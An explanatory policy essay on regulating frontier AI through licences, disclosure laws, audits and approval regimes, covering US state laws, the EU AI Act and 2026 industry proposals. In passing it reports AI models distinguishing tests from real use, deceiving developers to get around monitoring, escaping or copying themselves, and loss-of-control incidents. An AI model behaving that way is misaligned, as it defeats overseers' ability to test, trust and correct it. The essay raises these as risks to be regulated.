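# Support for AI development on condition of regulation: licences, standards, speed limits and whether they can work

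## What it means to support AI development on conditions

Conditional support for AI development is the view that companies may keep building the most advanced AI systems only while they meet stated requirements, with a stated consequence if they fail. Its supporters include heads of AI companies, legislators from both major American parties, consumer groups, and researchers who think AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about nearly everything else, including what the requirements should be.

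Conditional support lies between two simpler views. Unconditional support leaves AI developers under the same general law as any other business, while an outright ban forbids the work whatever the evidence shows. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat who helped found a House caucus on AI safety in December 2026, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll cited in the article, 91% of respondents wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. This suggests that most Americans agree with him, but "guardrails" is broad enough that respondents who want companies to publish a safety report could say yes, as could those who want all work halted until somebody proves it harmless.

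### Which systems, and which dangers

The rules in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them by risk, as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Its 24 authors, who came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, admitted that the definition was too loose to write into law.

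Legislators have therefore turned to compute thresholds, which they can express as a number. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the output of one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week as 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the European threshold in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of those chips at full speed, and the US threshold would take ten times as many. The compute used in training runs was then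 growing about fourfold a year, so the US threshold was roughly twenty months of growth above the European one.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing any secrets, and a small firm that cannot afford a giant training run never comes near it. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and techniques applied after the main training run can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation would. Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than the FLOP count, should generally determine which safeguards a model needs.

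Most recent proposals would have the tests cover four risk areas. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, gives the standard list. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

- **Cyberattack:** a model finds and exploits flaws in software on which banks, power grids or governments depend.
- **Biological weapons:** a model helps people without expert training to make a pathogen.
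- **Loss of control:** a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot correct.
- **Automated AI research:** AI models do the research that produces better AI models. When that loop runs without people, the usual name is full recursive self-improvement.

Automated AI research differs from the other risks on Amodei's list because research does not itself hurt anyone. Amodei includes it because it could accelerate the other three. It was not among the examples that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023, which were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control and mass-produced persuasive disinformation. Amodei's list no longer includes disinformation.

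The evidence is stronger for some of the four areas than for others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, found growing evidence of real cyberattacks that used AI. Its findings on biology were weaker but still worrying. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The report also discusses fraud, effects on jobs and the erosion of human autonomy, which a rule built around the four areas would not cover.

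### The four parts of a condition

Any condition on AI development has to specify which activity it covers, what test the developer must meet, who judges the result, and what happens if the developer fails it.

A condition can apply to training, use inside the company, or release to the public. Release is the natural place to start, because drug regulation requires approval at that stage, but a condition on release alone leaves gaps. A thief can steal a model before release, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and some models never go on sale because the developer uses them to invent things and sells the inventions. Automated AI research happens almost entirely inside the company, so a condition on release hardly reaches it. This is one reason recent demands have widened to cover more than release. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)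 and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

The test can concern paperwork (has the company published a safety plan?), conduct (does it guard its models against theft?) or the model itself (can it break into a defended network?). Who judges matters about as much. A company can assess itself or hire an auditor. A government can do the testing or authorise private bodies to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), observes that with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. It also cautions that if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI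 models, decides who passes, the test will constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

Drafters most often leave the consequence vague. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) identifies this gap in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill of mid-2026. The draft let CAISI penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records. It was unclear whether anything followed if the auditor reported that the developer's precautions were inadequate, which left the condition closer to advice. Consequences need not be all or nothing. Anderljung and colleagues describe fines, public naming and loss of a licence for developers that break the rules. For models, they describe a scale from unrestricted release, through release with extra safeguards, to no release.

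### One sentence, three regimes

Almost everyone in the debate would accept the condition "continue only if it is safe", but it can become at least three quite different laws, depending on how it is filled in along the four lines.

| | Nearly always met | Demanding | Perhaps never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Public release | Use inside the company and public release, for models above 10^26 FLOP | Training |
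| **Test** | The company has published a safety plan and declares that the model complies with it | The model stays within published limits in each of the four risk areas | Proof that neither the model nor any modified version of it can cause a catastrophe |
| **Judge** | The company | A regulator, on evidence from independent testers | A panel of scientists, who must all agree |
| **On failure** | A fine | No release or internal use until the model passes | Training does not begin |

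Under the left-hand version, the company writes the plan and judges its own compliance, so it can write a plan that it already satisfies. Something close to this happens in practice. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory and general terms.

The middle version can stop a model, but it also lets the developer try again, because the failed test shows what needs fixing. It depends heavily on the tests, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a pass may be less reliable than it looks.

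The right-hand version demands a guarantee of safety before training, so it works as a ban for as long as nobody can give that guarantee. Nobody can examine a model that does not yet exist, and no finite set of trials can prove that something will never happen. "We cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe," the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate about the models of 2023. People can also attach conditions to their support for stopping development. Amodei has said that he would be open to a verifiable pause in advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks this unlikely, so in practice his position leaves development running.

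Much of the difference between the three regimes is in how they treat a result that is neither a pass nor a fail, which is common with frontier models. The left-hand regime allows a model with such a result to be released, the right-hand one never lets its development begin, and the middle one needs a rule for who carries the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

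### From licensing to disclosure and back

The idea of a licence for frontier models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman's answer, in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, had all four parts of a condition. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results alongside the company and the agency, and the agency could take the licence away.

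Altman was less definite about where the licence should begin. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved, and that a threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate but harder to write. When pressed for examples of such abilities, he named changing people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create novel biological agents. He also said that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and not for the models of the day. The best-known industry endorsement of licensing was therefore for a scheme that would have required very little at the time.

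The other witnesses took positions that people still hold. Marcus wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which the developer must argue that benefits outweigh harms before a product reaches a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and turned the idea into a design with three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to ensure compliance. Licensing was the most stringent option in the third block. The paper distinguished a licence to deploy, which resembles drug approval, from a licence to develop. It described precedents for the second as rarer, citing the special certificates required for experimental aircraft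 and the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. It considered either kind of licence warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate. It also warned that hasty rules could rest on a poor understanding of the technology and become difficult to change.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US federal government then came to worry more about overregulation and actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, while international meetings shifted from safety towards investment and adoption. Only disclosure survived, and in 2025 California and New York passed laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei, whose company backed those laws, defends this retreat with a reasonable argument, though one that also suited every developer. He argues that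 nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed legislation would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, whereas disclosure would gather the evidence for better-aimed rules later.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and the mood in Washington changed within weeks. According to Bullock, the White House had spent months dismissing such worries but now ordered a voluntary programme to test models' offensive cyber capabilities before release, while senior officials talked of mandatory licensing like the FDA's. On 12 June the administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's related model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. It imposed a consequence, the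 fourth part of a condition, but had no published test and no settled judge.

In an essay the same month, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a regime modelled on aviation: mandatory third-party testing above a compute threshold in the four risk areas, and government power to block or reverse a release. He reserved stricter measures for a time when AI looks less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material. After Amodei promised in December to press for strong rules, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, replied that technology executives write the laws that are meant to regulate them. Marcus had also raised the worry of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they regulate, at the 2023 hearing. By then Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills, none yet law. All three would let the government block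 dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The positions

Supporters of disclosure would let development continue if companies publish how they manage the risks and allow outside inspection. Supporters of licensing want a regulator to approve each frontier model before the company releases it or, in stricter versions, before the company uses it at all. A newer camp accepts continued development but wants the law to limit how fast capabilities grow, especially where AI models do the research. Others would stop development at a set point until developers have shown that continuing is safe and the public agrees to it. This demand has roots in a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Opponents of special rules would apply existing law to harmful uses of AI and would not regulate how models are built.

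## Continue, if companies disclose and outsiders inspect

AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and supporters of disclosure want the law to narrow that gap first. Legislators would then write more exact rules once they had seen what companies and outside inspectors found.

Amodei defends this order by citing two problems with regulating a new technology. The first, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A duty to disclose does less damage than most rules if its drafters guess wrong. For example, if cyberattacks turn out to matter more than biological weapons, a duty to report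 test results still works, but a rule prescribing particular biological safeguards would need rewriting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the state's approach as a way to build evidence without freezing the technology.

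Disclosure laws can also make promises enforceable. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, but California's legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The state's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

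### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

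This definition seems to exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. It also omits automated AI research.

New York's legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included both in SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so mandatory audits were not a partisan issue there.

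The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of "systemic risk" includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out. Article 55 states providers' duties in general terms, and providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance some other way. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could demand information, gain access to models or recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

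| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Main documents** | Safety framework; report at each release | The same, plus registration | The same, plus registration | Risk assessment; report to the EU's AI Office before release |
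| **Incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| **Outside check** | Company describes its use of outsiders | Company describes its use of outsiders | Annual independent audit | External evaluators, under the Code |
| **Sanction** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Includes recall of the model |

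### A release under these rules

Suppose that in spring 2028, when all the duties in the table apply, a company with $2 billion in revenue wants to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The company needs a current disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois before it may develop, deploy or operate the model there. This requirement resembles a licence, but under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the company does not have to prove anything about the model. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

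The company sends each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own staff's use of the model, by default every three months. California lets the company specify another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to one. The public cannot obtain these summaries under either state's records law.

To release a model in Europe, the company must notify the Commission. If it has signed the Code, it must also analyse the systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It then submits a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The regulator therefore receives a report before release, which the state laws do not guarantee.

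The company must publish a transparency report for the American states by the day it releases the model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose the tests showed that the model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. None of the three state laws forbids the release if the company reports the result honestly and its own framework allows it. If the framework rules out such a release, releasing the model anyway is a violation, and a first fine can reach $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

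### An incident under these rules

Some months later, an unsupervised AI agent built on the model breaks into a European power company's control systems and cuts off a region's electricity. A company that has signed the Code must report this within two days of learning of it, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was responsible.

In the three states, whether the company must report the blackout depends on the damage. If the blackout seriously injures 60 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, the company must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

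Under the most natural reading of the state laws, the company need not report the blackout if it destroys $300 million of property but injures nobody. The same reading exempts the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with them. The laws do cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Otherwise the definition mostly leaves out the smaller failures from which regulators might learn before a large one. Widening it would not be simple. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

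State officials then review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. The public eventually sees only anonymised, aggregated information. These laws give neither the state offices nor the attorneys general the power to order the model's withdrawal, whereas the Commission can recall it from the European market.

### Who does the inspecting

Illinois has the most developed form of audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and all other materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted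 copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work as intended. That is an improvement over self-reporting. But the auditor checks compliance with the disclosure rules and the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. The company also chooses and pays the auditor.

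An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government has authorised to test or audit developers. The government can therefore insist on competence and withdraw authorisation from a body that is too lenient with its clients. The usual American template is FedRAMP, a federal programme in which accredited private firms assess the security of cloud services. A verification organisation could test the AI model as well as check the paperwork, if the law gave it access. It would still have reason to please the company if the company chose and paid it.

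Regulatory markets give private bodies a larger role. In the scheme proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of these bodies, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. Private regulators could hire specialists and revise their methods faster than a government agency. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to inspect the regulators closely and withdraw licences when necessary. With so few frontier developers as customers, a regulator could also depend on one or two clients for its income, which would make it hard to be strict. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would allow models to be evaluated by either a government agency or private organisations that the government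 authorises and inspects.

Embedded evaluators have the best access because they work inside the company and can see almost as much as an employee. They can follow a model through training and internal use instead of reading about it afterwards, which matters most for automated AI research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants. However, evaluators who share an office with the people they inspect may come to share their views. A company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave. The arrangement is much stronger if a law guarantees their access and requires them to report to the government.

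Government inspectors are not paid by the companies they inspect, but they need staff. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's oversight office only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The RAISE Act was due to take effect little more than three months later. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

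### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal version of this approach. It proposes that Congress adopt the core provisions shared by the three state laws and override state rules on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for CAISI evaluation before public release.

CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine developers' security, their internal use of models and their progress towards full recursive self-improvement.

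OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper. The Institute for Security and Technology, which reviewed each provision of the blueprint, accepts that it is legitimate to try to prevent a single government censor from controlling a company's releases. It also thinks that publicity and liability can discipline companies well enough for most purposes. They are weakest against catastrophe, because suing a developer after a biological attack does not undo the harm.

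The deadline makes this worse, because release becomes automatic when CAISI is too busy to finish its evaluation. The Institute calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and would rather give CAISI a time-limited extension, or funding matched to the number of models it has to evaluate. This seems clearly right, since a short extension would answer OpenAI's fair worry that an understaffed agency could hold up a product indefinitely, without waiving the evaluation.

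The Institute's other objections mostly concern details that the blueprint leaves for later.

| Provision | Objection | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Published reports** | The developer writes them and decides what to redact | Fixed contents, with an unredacted copy for a regulator |
| **Annual audits** | The developer pays the auditor, and hardly any qualified auditors exist | Rotation and independent selection, or government assessors |
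| **Incident reports** | The trigger is vague, and developers cannot observe incidents with models whose weights they have released | A defined trigger, deadline and recipient |
| **Whistleblower protection** | "Severe risk" has no definition | Terms precise enough for a retaliation case |
| **Liability** | It depends on how bad the harm is, not on how the developer behaved | A standard of care, and a rule on whether compliance is a defence |
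| **Measuring self-improvement** | CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it measures | Published methods, independent validation and final authorship by CAISI |

The last row may matter most in the long run, because whoever designs the test largely determines what the law requires. If the companies shape the benchmarks, they are in effect regulating themselves, even under a neutral statute. The Institute thinks CAISI needs the companies' help, since they have most of the expertise, but it wants CAISI to take their advice publicly and make the final decision itself.

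It also raises a concern about timing. Congress can preempt state laws with a single vote, but developing evaluation methods and training enough assessors would take years, and in the meantime the country could have neither working state rules nor a working federal replacement. The blueprint partly addresses this by proposing preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place" and introducing CAISI's new duties in phases. But "in place" could mean that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI can run it, and only the second reading would avoid a period without working rules. A bill could settle the matter by delaying preemption until CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations.

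### Whether disclosure stops anything

Critics of this approach object that a company can disclose a danger and carry on. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, found that it matched them only partially or vaguely, and called the regime foundational but limited. The US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force, gave nobody the power to take a model off the market.

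Still, disclosure can change what companies do. A company that must publish its test results has a reason to run better tests and fix the problems they reveal, since customers, journalists and courts may read the results. A whistleblower can expose a false report. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a falsified test must rely on older whistleblower law. New York's Act has no such protections (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

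These pressures work best on a company that cares about its reputation and expects to be around to pay damages. They work poorly on one that thinks it is months from a decisive lead over its rivals, which is also when it is most tempted to release a dangerous model. So the objection is right about the hardest cases, at least for the state laws. It applies less to the EU's rules, because the Commission can follow a report with a recall, although the model may already have done harm by then.

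Supporters can reply that disclosure was meant only as a first step, and the laws do provide for later ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from January 2027, and New York's office may add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. Spangler reported that Governor Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The Act's rulemaking clause mentions only implementing the existing provisions and adding reporting or publication duties, so a kill switch would probably need a new law.

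The weakness of this reply is timing, because the first official summaries of incidents are not due until January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The evidence that changed Amodei's mind came much sooner, because Anthropic chose to announce what Claude Mythos Preview could do. A company could instead have said nothing and kept such a model for internal use. SB 53 would then have required it to send California only a confidential summary of any risk assessment it had made.

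## Continue, if the government approves each model first

Supporters of licensing argue that disclosure is too weak because a company can report a danger truthfully and still release the model. They would require a regulator's approval before release, and some would also require it before internal use or training.

Their main argument is about harms that nobody can undo. For most products, the prospect of paying damages makes a company careful. But no AI company could pay for a pandemic, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing them further does not make it more careful. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, a recall cannot work either, because nobody can collect every copy. Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the United States created the Federal Aviation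 Administration (FAA) in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think a reactive approach may come too late for AI, because people might never recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than they are.

When the evidence about its safety is inconclusive, a model can go on sale if the regulator must prove danger, but is held back if the developer must prove safety. Supporters of licensing put the burden on the developer because it has most of the evidence, can pay for more, and earns the profits. They also distrust the companies' own accounts. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and called for the government to set the safety standards.

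Reviewing a model also delays its benefits. Suppose that a review delays each model by a month, that society loses $2 billion of benefits in that month, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points per model. These figures are invented, but they show that a very large possible harm is not enough to justify a licence. The review also has to catch dangerous models, because a regulator that runs the wrong tests causes the full delay without preventing any harm.

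### From notice to withdrawal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched how an approval regime could grow out of the reporting duties that the United States then had. With a few details from other proposals, the regime would work roughly as follows.

The company first notifies the regulator that it plans a training run above the compute threshold. To catch companies that don't report their runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the test shows only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

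Before training starts, the company submits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the training run is acceptably safe. The model does not exist yet, so the argument has to rest on predictions of its abilities, plans for testing it, and a description of how the company will protect it. In the early years the regulator might only comment, but later each run might need its approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already need approval from regulators. One reason to intervene this early is that the model could be stolen. When Belfield was writing, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

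Once the model exists, government staff or authorised outsiders test it. They need more access than a customer has, including to versions with the safeguards removed, to see what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards. They then test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

The regulator can approve the model, refuse it, or send it back for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. If the regulator does not decide in time, OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead, whereas under a licence the model waits. A staff shortage then lengthens the queue but leaves the check in place, so it harms developers and their customers rather than the public. In return, developers can fairly ask for a deadline, after which a senior official or a judge could promptly decide a late application.

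An approval covers the model and its safeguards, and can carry conditions. The regulator might let a company offer a model through its own servers but not publish the weights, or restrict advanced biology features to vetted laboratories. The regulator also has to define which changes need a new approval, because developers often update their models. Anthropic's legislative framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), contains a usable definition, although the company proposed it as a trigger for publishing new documentation. The definition covers a model that is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any its developer has deployed, and a model that is about as capable as an earlier one but has materially weaker safeguards.

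After release, the company reports incidents and the regulator can tighten the conditions or withdraw approval. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can cut off access within minutes. It has almost no effect once the weights are published, so the decision to allow publication deserves the strictest review.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. The FAA certifies a design and its components, then separately certifies a manufacturer to build copies of it. This approach suits AI models in one respect, because all copies of a model are identical and a single examination can cover millions of users.

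The comparison with aircraft is weaker when it comes to how much regulators can know about what they certify. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, then bend a real wing until it does. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will misbehave. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they may behave better when tested. And regulators can ground an aircraft type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, because they know where the aircraft are, but they may not know where every copy of a model is.

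Drug approval is better suited to products that nobody fully understands, because the FDA can approve a medicine if trials show that it works and is safe enough. The developer goes through laboratory research, animal studies, human trials and a formal review, and monitoring continues once the drug is on sale. Mark and Scher like this approach because the regulator is involved at each stage, which makes surprises after approval less likely. An AI company could similarly open a model to a few hundred vetted users, then to several thousand, and then to everyone.

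But a drug has a stated use, a dose and a group of patients, so a trial can measure whether it does more good than harm. A general-purpose model has no stated use. According to Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, which shows that a regulator can handle AI when the AI has a defined medical job. Some users of a general-purpose model will also try to turn it into a weapon, which patients in a drug trial do not do with the drug. Delay is another problem, because a frontier model that waited even one year for approval would be out of date. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulator, and he wants to shorten that.

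Nuclear licensing most closely resembles the most demanding AI proposals. A reactor needs one permit before construction and another before operation, which correspond to approval before training and approval before use. Regulators also require features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that the equivalents for AI are isolation from outside networks and barriers that stop the weights from leaving the company.

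Belfield adds that frontier AI may be easier to supervise than nuclear materials. Each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This advantage would shrink if better algorithms, or methods for training across many small sites, made giant data centres unnecessary. It also applies mainly to training, because a thief can copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a reactor.

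Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI models have no such record, and this is the main difficulty with all three comparisons. The three industries offer good designs for a licensing procedure, but their regulators can draw on decades of experience when deciding what counts as safe. An AI regulator would have to write its standards while applicants waited. Salvador favours approval regulation but recommends that governments pursue a series of preparatory measures before applying it to frontier models. That order seems right, although something else has to control the risk in the meantime.

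### Anthropic's June proposal

In his essay of 10 June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models only for risks in the four areas, and companies to be protected from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, details that power and the mandatory outside testing.

It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Since developers might shop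 around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

The power to block is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic's framework sets out possible approaches to blocking, with no firm recommendation among them, and in these an agency acts only after finding a violation. The violations are:

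- missing reports or evaluations;
- an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest;
- an evaluator who did not get enough time or access;
- a finding, by the company or the evaluator, that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further models until it corrects the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish before the company releases the model. The company can therefore sell a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, whereas a licence would require approval first.

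Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposal. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal, according to Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The accusation is plausible. Anthropic already publishes much of what the framework would require, so a law based on it would cost its less careful rivals more. But the thresholds exempt small companies, and the framework opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. A company that wanted only light, uniform rules would have had little reason to include that condition.

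### Approval without a statute

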